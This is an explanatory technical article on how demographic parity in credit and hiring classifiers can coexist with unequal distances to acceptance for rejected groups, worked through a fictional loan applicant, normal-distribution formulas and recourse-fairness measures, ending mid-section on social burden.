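# Unequal Recourse under Equal Acceptance Rates: Demographic Parity and the Fairness of Algorithmic Recourse

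## Acceptance decisions, demographic parity and recourse

Many lenders, employers and public agencies use classifiers, statistical models that accept or reject people, to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a service. A classifier meets demographic parity, one standard of fairness, when it accepts the same share of each group, for instance the same share of women as of men. Algorithmic recourse is a rejected person's ability to get accepted by changing things about themselves that they can change, such as their debts.

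### How a lender's classifier reaches a decision

For example, an applicant named Ruth asks a bank for a loan. The bank knows that she holds five credit cards, owes $3,250, has no savings or retirement account, and once defaulted on a loan. Machine-learning researchers call these facts features. The bank's classifier turns them into a single number, her score. The bank accepts everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off and rejects everyone else.

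Suppose the bank starts each applicant at 678 points and then adds or subtracts as follows.

| Feature | Points | Ruth's value | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | −9 for each card | 5 | −45 |
| Debt | −1 for each $125 owed | $3,250 | −26 |
| Savings account | +10 | none | 0 |
| Retirement account | +8 | none | 0 |
| Any past default | −25 | yes | −25 |

Ruth's score is 582 and the cut-off is 600, so the bank rejects her. Her shortfall, the distance in score between a rejected person and the cut-off, is 18 points. Her cards, debts and accounts match those of a hypothetical applicant in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019), but the point values and the past default are invented for illustration. A classifier that adds up weighted features in this way is called linear. The paper's credit data sets have 10 to 26 features rather than five,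 but the arithmetic is of the same kind.

### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or religion. The acceptance rate of a group is the share of its applicants whom the bank accepts. If 1,000 women and 2,000 men apply, and the bank accepts 300 of the women and 600 of the men, both acceptance rates are 30 percent. The bank then satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity:

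P(accepted | group 1) = P(accepted | group 2)

The vertical bar means "given membership of", so each side is the probability that the bank accepts an applicant from that group. The condition compares acceptance rates, not the number of people accepted. It does not depend on whether the applicants would have repaid or whether the score uses sex as a feature.

Two acceptance rates are almost never exactly equal, so checking for demographic parity in practice requires a tolerance. The best-known is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) set out in its guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures. Federal agencies generally take a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and an employer whose procedure has adverse impact must normally show that the procedure is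 a valid guide to job performance. If Ruth's bank were hiring and accepted 30 percent of women, it would pass with 36 percent of men accepted (a ratio of 0.83) but fail with 40 percent (a ratio of 0.75).

Under the guidelines, the four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb. A gap too small to breach it can still count against an employer if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. Agencies may overlook a larger gap when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or when special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. They look first at the result of the whole selection process, called the "bottom line", and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually leave the separate stages alone.

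The rule's legal standing has become precarious. In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) set out how Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, might apply to the adverse impact of hiring tools that use AI. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. As the Justice Department summarised the objection, employers could face liability for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which put pressure on them to discriminate by race.

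The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action on their interpretive parts for November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal is under review at the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would still be in place in early December 2026, but not for much longer. Rescission would not abolish liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls disproportionately on one group, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it.

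The guidelines concern jobs, so they never bound Ruth's bank as a lender. Lending is covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and for decades the regulation that implements it recognised an "effects test" modelled on employment law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a final rule of April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in which it interprets the Act as giving no authority for disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs are challenging it in federal court, where the briefing runs to 12 January 2027. Unless they win, the revised regulation gives Ruth no claim under the Act based only on how the bank's scoring affects women.

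Demographic parity itself is a statistical property, and a bank or an auditor can compute it whatever the law requires.

### Recourse as an optimisation problem

Ruth has been rejected and wants to know what she can do about it. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a *fixed* model. The bank keeps its point values and cut-off the same, so any change has to come from Ruth. If she has no recourse, the bank will keep rejecting her for as long as it uses the model.

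To make this precise, write *x* for the list of Ruth's features and *f*(*x*) for the decision, with +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An action *a* is a list of changes, one for each feature, with a zero wherever she changes nothing. Ruth's best course is the solution to this problem:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The first condition requires that the changes turn the rejection into an acceptance. The second restricts the search to *A*(*x*), the set of actions feasible from Ruth's starting point. She can change her number of credit cards only by whole numbers. She cannot undo a past default, so the only feasible change to that feature is zero. Ustun and colleagues call such a feature immutable. Other features can change in only one direction, such as holding a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose.

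The cost function measures the effort a change takes. It must be zero when nothing changes, and it must not decrease as a change gets larger. The analyst otherwise chooses the function, and the answer depends on that choice and on any causal effects that changing one feature has on others. Ruth's recourse cost is the smallest cost of any change that solves the problem.

Ruth can gain the 18 points she needs in several ways. She can close two cards, pay her debt down to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account (either account alone would leave her short). She can also combine steps, such as closing one card and repaying $1,125. Ustun and colleagues call a list of such options a flipset, because each option would flip the decision. Which option is easiest depends on the cost function. Someone with $2,250 to spare would presumably pay down the debt, and someone who never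 uses two of her cards would close them.

Since cards and accounts come in whole units, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem with integer programming, which optimises over discrete choices. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action for a person or prove that none exists.

That proof would be useful if, for example, the bank raised its cut-off to 680. Even if Ruth closed every card, repaid every dollar and opened both accounts, she would reach only 671, because she would still lose 25 points for the old default. An otherwise identical applicant who had never defaulted could reach 696. Ustun and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 30,000 credit card customers, where they traced missing recourse to a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest that a lender could instead use a record of *recent* default,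 which would clear with time.

With a linear classifier, every rejected person has recourse if people can freely change every feature and the classifier accepts some people and rejects others. If the classifier includes an immutable feature and all the features have limits, some rejected people may have no recourse. If the features have no limits, a single changeable feature is enough to guarantee everyone recourse, but the change required may be unrealistic. An applicant who must raise her income from $50,000 to $1 million technically has recourse but is unlikely to achieve it. An analyst therefore has to check both whether recourse exists and how difficult it is to achieve.

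### What a rejected applicant learns

It is easy to confuse recourse with a counterfactual explanation, which accounts for a decision by describing a similar person whom the classifier would have accepted. von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the standard definition. For a rejected person with features *x*, a counterfactual explanation is the profile *x*′ that solves

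minimise *d*(*x*′, *x*), subject to *f*(*x*′) = +1

where *d* is some measure of distance between profiles. This looks much like the recourse problem, but the feasible set has gone, and distance has replaced the cost of acting.

Ruth's case shows the difference. If distance is the number of features that differ, no accepted profile is closer to Ruth's than that of a woman who matches her in everything except the default and scores 607. "The bank would have accepted you if you had never defaulted" is true and informative about the decision, but useless as advice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation tells a person what profile she would need, but may not give her a feasible way to reach it. A search for such explanations may also miss a workable change when one exists, so its failure does not prove that a person lacks recourse. Ustun and colleagues raise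 this problem for a well-known method that considers only changes between people already in the training data.

In the United States, Ruth will receive an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles anyone denied credit to an explanation of the principal reason, and the 2026 amendments to the regulation do not change this. Her largest deduction is the 45 points for credit cards, so her notice might read "too many credit cards". That is accurate, but it does not tell her that closing two cards would be enough but closing one would not, or that she could keep all five and pay down her debt instead. If the principal reason had been her default, the notice would have told her nothing she could act on.

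Ustun and colleagues propose that lenders add a flipset to the notice. But a flipset that omits some of the model's features can mislead. Ruth might close two cards as instructed, borrow another $125, and reapply with a score of 599. The lender would have to warn her about what must stay the same, or recommend changes large enough to leave a margin. Lenders may also resist, since applicants who pooled their flipsets could start to reconstruct the model.

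### Fixed people and fixed classifiers

A fairness test on decisions and an analysis of recourse can use the same data from Ruth's bank, but von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that they hold different things fixed. In a test such as demographic parity, the analyst considers people as they are on the day they apply and counts the outcomes in each group. If the counts don't satisfy the test, the remedy is to change the classifier. In an analysis of recourse, the classifier stays the same and the analyst asks what people can do to change their own outcomes.

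The parity calculation compares the bank's rejection rates, which are 70% for both women (700 of 1,000, including Ruth) and men (1,400 of 2,000). The recourse calculation is based on what rejected applicants could change to be accepted, and Ruth could get the loan by closing two credit cards. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, according to von Kügelgen and colleagues, although Ustun and colleagues did compare the recourse of men and women in a German credit dataset.

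Recourse becomes relevant to demographic parity when we compare it across groups. Suppose Ruth's bank satisfies demographic parity exactly, accepting 30 percent of women and 30 percent of men. Can the women it rejects gain acceptance as easily as the men it rejects? If not, is the bank treating those women unfairly despite its equal acceptance rates?

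## Why equal acceptance rates leave the distance to acceptance open

Ruth's bank rejects 700 women and 1,400 men, which is 70 percent of each group. Suppose half of the rejected women score 582, as Ruth does, and the other half score 540. Half of the rejected men score 594 and the other half score 588. The cut-off is 600, so the rejected women fall short by 39 points on average and the rejected men by 9. The acceptance rates are still equal, because each rejection counts the same whether the applicant misses the cut-off by one point or by a hundred.

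Economists have the same difficulty measuring poverty. The share of a population below the poverty line does not change if everyone below it gets poorer, so economists also report how far below the line those people are. The counterpart for a classifier is the mean shortfall of a group's rejected members.

Under a single cut-off, a woman and a man who both score 582 are 18 points short. The averages differ because more of the women score far below the cut-off, not because the bank treats equal scores differently.

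### One point on the curve

Write *F*(*s*) for the share of a group that scores below *s*. Statisticians call *F* the group's cumulative distribution. It is 0 for scores lower than anyone's, climbs as *s* rises, and reaches 1 once *s* passes the top score. At the cut-off *t*, *F*(*t*) is the share of the group that the bank rejects, so demographic parity is the condition

*F*₁(*t*) = *F*₂(*t*)

where the subscripts mark the two groups. This is one equation about one point on each curve.

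The mean shortfall depends on everything to the left of that point. To see why, count an accepted person's shortfall as zero, so that nobody's is negative. The average of a quantity that cannot be negative equals the probability that it exceeds *u*, added up over every value of *u* from zero upwards. A shortfall exceeds *u* when the score is below *t* − *u*, and the probability of that is *F*(*t* − *u*). Adding these probabilities up gives the area under *F* to the left of the cut-off. That area is an average over the whole group, accepted members included, so it has to be divided by the rejected share:

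mean shortfall = (1 / *F*(*t*)) × ∫ *F*(*s*) d*s*, taken over all scores below *t*

For the women at Ruth's bank, *F* is 0 up to 540, 0.35 from there to 582, and 0.70 from there to 600. The area is 0.35 × 42 + 0.70 × 18 = 27.3, and dividing by 0.70 gives the 39 points. For the men, the area is 6.3, which gives 9 points.

Parity makes the divisor the same for both groups, so the ratio of their mean shortfalls is the ratio of the two areas. Parity puts almost no limit on those areas. Each curve has to start at 0, never fall, and reach 0.70 at the cut-off, but it can otherwise take any shape. The rejected men could all score 599 while the rejected women all score 400, giving mean shortfalls of 1 and 200. If scores can take fractional values, the ratio has no upper limit, since one group's rejected members can score arbitrarily close to the cut-off.

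A parity test therefore doesn't detect changes that affect only people already below the cut-off. Suppose the bank starts deducting 50 points for bankruptcy, and the only applicants who have been bankrupt are 140 of the 700 rejected women. The deduction changes no decisions, so parity still holds, but the rejected women's mean shortfall rises from 39 points to 49.

Equal acceptance rates would guarantee equal shortfalls only if they held at every cut-off up to 600, because the two curves would then coincide over that range. An auditor who also checks the rates at 560 and 580 learns a little more about the curves, but anyone who has the scores can compute the shortfalls directly.

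### Normally distributed scores

Real scores rarely cluster at just two values. A common model for them is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is determined by its mean *μ* and its spread *σ* (the standard deviation). Under this model, we can work out what parity implies for the shortfalls.

Measure the cut-off's distance above the group's mean in units of the group's spread:

*z* = (*t* − *μ*) / *σ*

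The rejected share is then Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1. Since Φ always rises with *z*, two groups have the same rejection rate only if they have the same *z*. So under normality, parity means the cut-off lies the same number of spreads above (or below) the mean in both groups.

The next ingredient is the average score of the people below the cut-off. Let *φ* be the height of the standard bell curve. Its slope at any point *x* is −*xφ*(*x*), so adding up *xφ*(*x*) over everything below *z* gives −*φ*(*z*). Dividing by the rejected share turns this total into an average, −*φ*(*z*)/Φ(*z*), and converting back to points gives *μ* − *σφ*(*z*)/Φ(*z*). Subtracting that from the cut-off leaves

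mean shortfall = *σ* × (*z* + *φ*(*z*)/Φ(*z*))

The bracket depends only on *z*, which parity makes equal for both groups. It therefore cancels when one shortfall is divided by the other:

mean shortfall of group 2 / mean shortfall of group 1 = *σ*₂ / *σ*₁

If one group's scores are twice as spread out as the other's, its rejected members are on average twice as far from acceptance, whatever share the bank accepts.

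The same ratio holds between individuals with the same rank in their own groups, because a given percentile is the same number of spreads below the cut-off in each group. If the bank accepts 30 percent of each group and the spreads are 40 and 80 points, the people at the tenth percentile fall short by 72 and 144 points, and those at the sixtieth by 11 and 22. Using the median instead of the mean, or looking only at the worst-off tenth, would therefore not make the disparity proportionally smaller.

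The size of the bracket depends on how selective the bank is.

| Share accepted in each group | Mean shortfall in spreads | Points, if the spread is 40 | Points, if the spread is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 59 | 118 |
| 30% | 1.02 | 41 | 82 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 32 | 64 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 25 | 51 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 19 | 38 |

So a stricter bank leaves its rejected applicants further away on average, but by less than the rise in the cut-off. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, show that the slope of *φ*(*z*)/Φ(*z*) always lies between −1 and 0, so the bracket rises more slowly than *z*. If the bank raises a group's cut-off by ten points, the mean shortfall rises by less than ten, because the newly rejected people are all close to the cut-off and pull the average down. The ratio between the groups stays at 2 throughout the table, while the difference in points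 grows from 19 to 59.

All of this holds for any two distributions with the same shape, bell-shaped or not, where one is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, as long as the scores have no gap around the cut-off. It no longer holds when the shapes differ.

### A shared cluster at the top

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) draw three pairs of score distributions in which a classifier satisfies demographic parity but the rejected members of a disadvantaged group are further from the cut-off. In one pair, each group has a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. The high-scoring clusters coincide, but the disadvantaged group's low-scoring cluster has a lower mean.

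To put numbers on the schematic drawing, suppose each cluster contains half of its group and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The high clusters both have a mean of 10, the low clusters have means of 4 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the cut-off is 7. The bank then accepts almost exactly the high clusters, which is 50.0 percent of the first group and 49.9 percent of the second. Rejected applicants fall short of the cut-off by an average of about 3 in the first group and 6 in the second.

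Every cluster here has the same spread, but the standard deviations of the whole groups are 3.2 and 4.6. Their ratio is about 1.5, while the ratio of shortfalls is 2. An auditor who assumed the scores were normally distributed and compared the standard deviations would understate the inequality.

If the cut-off moves anywhere between 6 and 8, both groups' acceptance rates stay within about a percentage point of 50 percent, but the shortfalls change. They are 2.1 and 5.0 at a cut-off of 6, and 3.9 and 6.9 at a cut-off of 8. The difference between them stays close to 3 points, while the ratio falls from 2.4 to below 1.8. With normally distributed scores and equal acceptance rates, the ratio stays constant instead. Whether a stricter cut-off makes recourse more unequal can therefore depend on whether inequality is measured as a ratio or a difference.

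Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two students, Anne and Dawn, whom an algorithm turns down for a gifted programme. Anne's score is just below the cut-off and Dawn's is far below it, probably because of their families' circumstances. Bell and colleagues use the two-cluster pair in their simulations, and they attribute the gap between the low clusters to unequal chances to build up qualifications before applying, rather than to innate ability. This explanation is a premise of their model, but the arithmetic would be the same if the gap had another cause, such as a bankruptcy deduction that one group incurs more often.

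### Equal means and unequal spreads

In another of the pairs, both groups have the same mean and differ only in spread. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example in which a credit card company measures income relative to the average and approves everyone above zero. Incomes in one group follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Incomes in the other follow N(0, 4), which has a standard deviation of 2.

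Half of each group has an above-average income, and the company approves 50 percent of both. At *z* = 0 the bracket is *φ*(0)/Φ(0) = 0.399/0.5 = 0.80, so the mean shortfall is 0.80 in the first group and 1.60 in the second. Rejected people in the higher-variance group have to raise their incomes by twice as much, on average. The classifier in this example approves exactly those who ought to be approved. It also satisfies several other standards of fair prediction besides parity, so a badly built model cannot explain the inequality.

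The example does depend on a convenient cut-off. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that, for normal scores with equal means, a single cut-off gives groups with different spreads the same acceptance rate only if it accepts exactly half of the candidates. If it accepts fewer, the group with the wider spread has the higher acceptance rate, because more of its members have very high scores, and if it accepts more than half, that group has the lower rate, because more of its members have very low scores. With the income cut-off at 1, the company would approve 16 percent of the first group and 31 percent of the second. At −1, it would approve 84 and 69 percent.

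The example is relevant in practice even though no real lender approves exactly 50 percent of each group, because auditors test for parity with a tolerance, and the four-fifths rule allows a large one. With these two income distributions, every cut-off up to about 0.43 passes it. At 0.4 the company approves 34 and 42 percent, a ratio of 0.82, and the mean shortfalls are 0.96 and 1.75. At −1 the ratio is also 0.82, and the shortfalls are 0.53 and 1.28. Over a wide range of cut-offs, a lender could therefore pass the usual check for adverse impact while one group's rejected applicants were, on average, roughly twice as far from approval as the other's.

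### Unequal means and unequal spreads

Bell and colleagues' remaining pair differs in both respects, which is probably the commonest situation in practice. Let scores in group 1 have a mean of 600 and a spread of 40, and let those in group 2 have a mean of 560 and a spread of 80. A single cut-off gives parity if it lies equally many spreads from both means:

(*t* − 600) / 40 = (*t* − 560) / 80

The only solution is *t* = 640, where *z* is 1 for both groups.

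| Cut-off | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Group 1 mean shortfall | Group 2 mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 21.0 | 63.8 |
| 600 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 31.9 | 80.7 |
| 640 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 51.5 | 103.0 |
| 680 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 82.2 | 131.1 |

At 640 the bank accepts 15.9 percent of each group, and the shortfalls have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the spreads. The other rows show that acceptance rates are a poor guide to shortfalls. At 600, group 2 has both the lower acceptance rate and the larger shortfall. At 680 the bank accepts group 2 almost three times as often as group 1, so a regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would think group 1 was the disadvantaged group. Yet the people the bank rejects from group 2 are still 49 points further from acceptance than those it rejects from group 1.

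The group with the lower average can have the smaller mean shortfall. Suppose the spreads are the other way round, so that group 1 has a mean of 600 and a spread of 80, and group 2 has a mean of 560 and a spread of 40. Parity now requires a cut-off of 520, where *z* is −1 and the bank accepts 84.1 percent of each group. Group 1's mean shortfall is 42 points and group 2's is 21, because the bank rejects only the bottom 16 percent of each group and group 1 has the longer lower tail.

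Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, give the general rule for where this balance falls. Call the group with the wider spread A and the other B. When a selector applies one cut-off to everyone, the two acceptance rates are equal only if the share accepted is

Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / (*σ*_A − *σ*_B))

Below that share, A has the higher acceptance rate, and above it B does. In the original example the fraction is −40/40 = −1, and Φ(−1) is 15.9 percent. With the spreads swapped, the fraction is +1, and Φ(1) is 84.1 percent.

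The rule also works in reverse. If a bank has normal scores, one cut-off and exact parity, and it accepts fewer than half of its applicants, the group with the wider spread must have the lower mean. Ruth's bank accepts 30 percent. If women's scores there had a spread of 80 and men's a spread of 40, parity at a cut-off of 600 would require means of 558 for women and 579 for men. The wider spread would offset the women's lower mean, so the acceptance rates would match, but it would also leave rejected women twice as far below the cut-off, on average, as rejected men. At a bank that accepts more than half, the group with the wider spread must have the higher mean. If the spreads are equal, the means must be equal too, so the two groups have identical distributions and identical shortfalls.

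### Separate cut-offs for each group

With a single cut-off, then, normal scores with unequal spreads produce exact parity at only one acceptance rate. A bank that wants parity at some other rate can give each group its own cut-off. To accept a share *α* of a group, it sets

*t* = *μ* + *σ* × Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of spreads from the mean. This amounts to ranking each group separately and accepting the same top share of each. Bell and colleagues test a rule of this kind in their simulations.

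Separate cut-offs remove the part of the inequality that comes from a difference in means. Suppose both groups have a spread of 40, with means of 600 and 560. Under a common cut-off of 600, the bank accepts 50 percent of group 1 and 16 percent of group 2, and the shortfalls are 32 and 52. If it lowers group 2's cut-off to 560, it accepts 50 percent of each group, and both shortfalls are 32. Separate cut-offs also cancel a bias that takes the same number of points off everyone in one group. The group's cut-off falls by as much as its mean, so the bias no longer affects the acceptance rate or the shortfall.

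When the groups' spreads differ, equal acceptance rates leave their mean shortfalls unequal. In the earlier example, the means are 600 and 560 and the spreads are 40 and 80. To accept 30 percent of each group, the bank needs cut-offs of 621 and 602, and the mean shortfalls are 41 and 82. To accept half of each group, it needs cut-offs of 600 and 560, and the mean shortfalls are 32 and 64. With separate cut-offs, the bank can achieve parity at any acceptance rate, but the second group's mean shortfall is always twice the first's.

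With different cut-offs, people with the same score can also be at different distances from acceptance. If the cut-offs are 621 for group 1 and 602 for group 2, a person who scores 610 gets the loan if she belongs to group 2 and is 11 points short if she belongs to group 1. Yet the rejected members of group 2 are twice as far from their cut-off as those of group 1 are from theirs. In the income example, the company would have to set cut-offs of 0.52 and 1.05 to approve 30 percent of each group, so the higher-variance group would face both a higher cut-off and a longer average distance to it (2.04 against 1.02). Emelianov and colleagues (2020) show that, in general, when the groups have equal means, the cut-offs' distances from the mean have the same ratio as the groups' spreads.

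The two-cluster population gives a different result again, because its two groups have differently shaped distributions. If the bank accepts 25 percent of each group, the cut-off falls in the middle of the shared high cluster, at 10 for both groups, and the mean shortfalls are 4.3 and 6.3. If it accepts 75 percent, the cut-offs fall in the middle of the two low clusters, at 4 and 1, and the mean shortfall is 0.80 in both groups. Separate cut-offs therefore make no difference at 25 percent and remove the inequality at 75 percent. Their effect depends on where the acceptance rate places them in the groups' distributions.

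A selector may equalise the rates purely out of self-interest. In Emelianov and colleagues' 2020 model, true quality has the same distribution in two groups, but the selector sees only a noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, with more noise for one group. If the selector ignores this difference and takes the highest estimates, imposing parity raises the average quality of the people selected. This is because a single cut-off lets in too many members of the noisier group whose estimates are too high or, when the selector takes more than half of the candidates, shuts out too many whose estimates are too low. Under parity, the rejected members of the noisier group would still be further from their cut-off. Separate cut-offs also require the selector to use group membership, and Emelianov and colleagues note in 2021 that some selectors may not, giving admissions based on standardised tests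 as an example.

### Where unequal spreads come from

The people in one group may differ from each other more in income or whatever else the score measures, or the score may measure them less precisely. Emelianov and colleagues give examples of both. Researchers have found that boys' and girls' results vary to different degrees on certain tests, although it is impossible to tell from the results alone whether ability or measurement is responsible, and the general claim that one sex is more variable is controversial. A recruiter may judge candidates from domestic schools more accurately than those from foreign ones. A board choosing a chief executive has less experience to judge women by because it has seen few in the job (only one ran a top-40 French company between 2016 and 2020), and an algorithm with less data about a group has the same problem.

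Blattner and Nelson (2021) provide the best evidence that this happens in lending. In *How Costly is Noise?*, they linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised US consumers to property and mortgage records and tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted later default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. The AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority and low-income applicants. Using a model of how mortgage lenders decide, they estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

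They also found that the gap in predictive power came mostly from missing information in the credit reports, which a better algorithm cannot supply. Minority and low-income applicants more often have "thin" files, with few loans or few years of history, and differences in the make-up of the files accounted for roughly half of the gap. Much of the rest was among people with no recorded default. Fitting a separate model to each group, or giving the smaller group more weight, made little difference, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. This suggests that the main cause was not a model fitted mostly to the majority.

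Blattner and Nelson measured how well the scores predict default, not how widely they are spread. Whether noisier scores are also more widely spread, and so produce longer shortfalls, depends on what the lender does with the noise.

Suppose that true creditworthiness has a mean of 600 points and a standard deviation of 60 in both groups. Each person's score is her true creditworthiness plus random noise, which has a standard deviation of 25 for the majority and 55 for the minority. Variances add, so the scores have standard deviations of √(60² + 25²) = 65 and √(60² + 55²) ≈ 81. The minority's noise is 2.2 times as large, but its scores are only 1.25 times as spread out, because most of the variation in scores comes from true creditworthiness. If the bank accepts everyone who scores 600 or more, it accepts half of each group, and rejected applicants fall short by an average of 52 points in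 the majority and 65 in the minority.

Now suppose the bank knows how noisy the scores are and corrects for it. Its best estimate of a person's true value lies between her score and her group's average, and is closer to the average when the score is noisier. In Emelianov and colleagues' formula, the spread of the corrected estimates is the true variance divided by the spread of the raw scores, which gives 3,600/65 = 55 for the majority and 3,600/81 = 44 for the minority. With the cut-off still at 600, the bank again accepts half of each group, but the order of the mean shortfalls is reversed, with 44 for the majority and 35 for the minority.

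| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the noise | 25 | 55 |
| Spread of the raw scores | 65 | 81 |
| Mean shortfall, raw scores | 52 | 65 |
| Spread of the corrected estimates | 55 | 44 |
| Mean shortfall, corrected estimates | 44 | 35 |

The correction also reverses which group a strict selector favours. A single high cut-off on raw scores lets in more of the noisier group. After the correction, it lets in fewer, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out for an evaluator who pulls every score towards the mean. Which group ends up further from acceptance therefore depends on whether the cut-off applies to the raw score or the corrected estimate. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender corrects for the precision of a noisy credit score, whereas a bank that applied a fixed cut-off to the score itself would be in the raw-score case.

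Lu and Smits prove that, in the uncorrected case, if two groups have the same distribution of true value and a selector accepts the same share of each, the people it accepts from the group with noisier assessments have true values no higher on average than those it accepts from the other. Since the groups have the same overall average, the people it rejects from the noisier group must be at least as good, on average, as those it rejects from the other. In the lending example, the rejected minority applicants are more creditworthy on average, with true values 35 points below the cut-off against 44 for the rejected majority applicants, yet their scores are 65 points short rather than 52. Reapplying would tend to correct noise that came from luck on the day, but noise from a thin credit file will last until the file fills up.

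A gap in mean shortfall does not show what caused it. Lu and Smits make the same point about gaps between two groups' average benefit from a treatment, which can come from real differences in benefit, noisier decisions about one group, or different cut-offs. An auditor who has only a bank's scores and cut-offs can compute the shortfalls exactly, but she would also need to know who went on to repay to tell whether a wider spread comes from the applicants or from the measurement.

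## Ways to measure whether recourse is equal, and where they disagree

An auditor who knows every rejected applicant's shortfall still has to choose how to compare the groups. She could compare the average shortfalls, count how many people in each group could reach the cut-off with reasonable effort, or look only at applicants the bank should have accepted. These comparisons can favour different groups, even for the same classifier. For simplicity, this section assumes for now that gaining a point of score takes the same effort in both groups, so a person's shortfall measures the effort she needs to reach the cut-off.

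### Mean cost among the rejected

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, turned the comparison of averages into a formal definition. They write *r*(*x*) for the distance from a rejected person's features *x* to the nearest profile that the classifier accepts. The inequality between two groups is then

| mean *r*(*x*) among group 1's rejected − mean *r*(*x*) among group 2's rejected |

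and they search for the most accurate classifier that keeps this within a chosen tolerance. They allow some features to count as harder to change than others, but they leave out the feasible set *A*(*x*), because they wanted to compare groups rather than advise individuals.

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, call the same kind of average a group's burden. Their software needs only the classifier's decisions. It generates random profiles that the classifier accepts, then repeatedly mutates and recombines the ones closest to the rejected person. They tried it on Adult, a standard data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The burden was higher for Black people and those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups.

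The mean recourse cost measures how much a rejected member of a group has to do on average. In the earlier example, with group means of 600 and 560 and spreads of 40 and 80, a cut-off of 640 gives parity, but the mean recourse costs are 51.5 and 103.0.

A group's mean shortfall can fall when the bank treats the group worse. Ruth's bank rejects 700 of 1,000 women, and those 700 are 39 points short on average. If a new deduction lowered 100 accepted women's scores to 599, one point short, the mean shortfall among rejected women would drop to 34 points, even though nobody would be closer to a loan and 100 women would have lost theirs.

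### Expected cost over the whole group

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, avoid this problem by averaging over everyone in the group and counting accepted people as zero:

expected cost = mean recourse cost among the rejected × rejection rate

This figure measures the effort that a member of the group, not yet knowing the bank's decision, can expect to need. For the women at Ruth's bank, the new deduction raises it slightly, from 27.3 points to 27.4.

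They object to the mean because it ignores how many people have to bear the cost. If a bank rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another of the same size, and the mean cost is the same in both, the second group bears ten times the total cost. On one data set, they found that the classifier Gupta and colleagues designed to equalise mean cost gave two groups similar means, but one group had a much higher expected cost because the classifier rejected more of its members.

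Under exact parity the rejection rates are equal, so the two measures give the same ratio. The 600/560 example shows how their ratios differ at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Rejected, group 1 | Rejected, group 2 | Ratio of mean costs | Ratio of expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 69% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 640 | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 680 | 98% | 93% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Even under demographic parity, the difference in points among the rejected does not match the difference over the whole group. At 640, the first is 51.5 points and the second is 43.3.

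Approximate parity can leave a large discrepancy when a lender accepts most applicants. A lender that accepts 90 percent of one group and 73 percent of another passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.81. But it rejects 10 percent of the first group and 27 percent of the second, so even if the mean cost of recourse among rejected applicants is the same in both groups, the second group's expected cost is 2.7 times the first's.

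### Social burden

Neither measure distinguishes an applicant who would have defaulted from one who would have repaid. Social burden, which Barrainkua and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Milli and colleagues, counts only the costs that fall on qualified people:

social burden = mean recourse cost among the qualified but rejected × share of the qualified who are rejected

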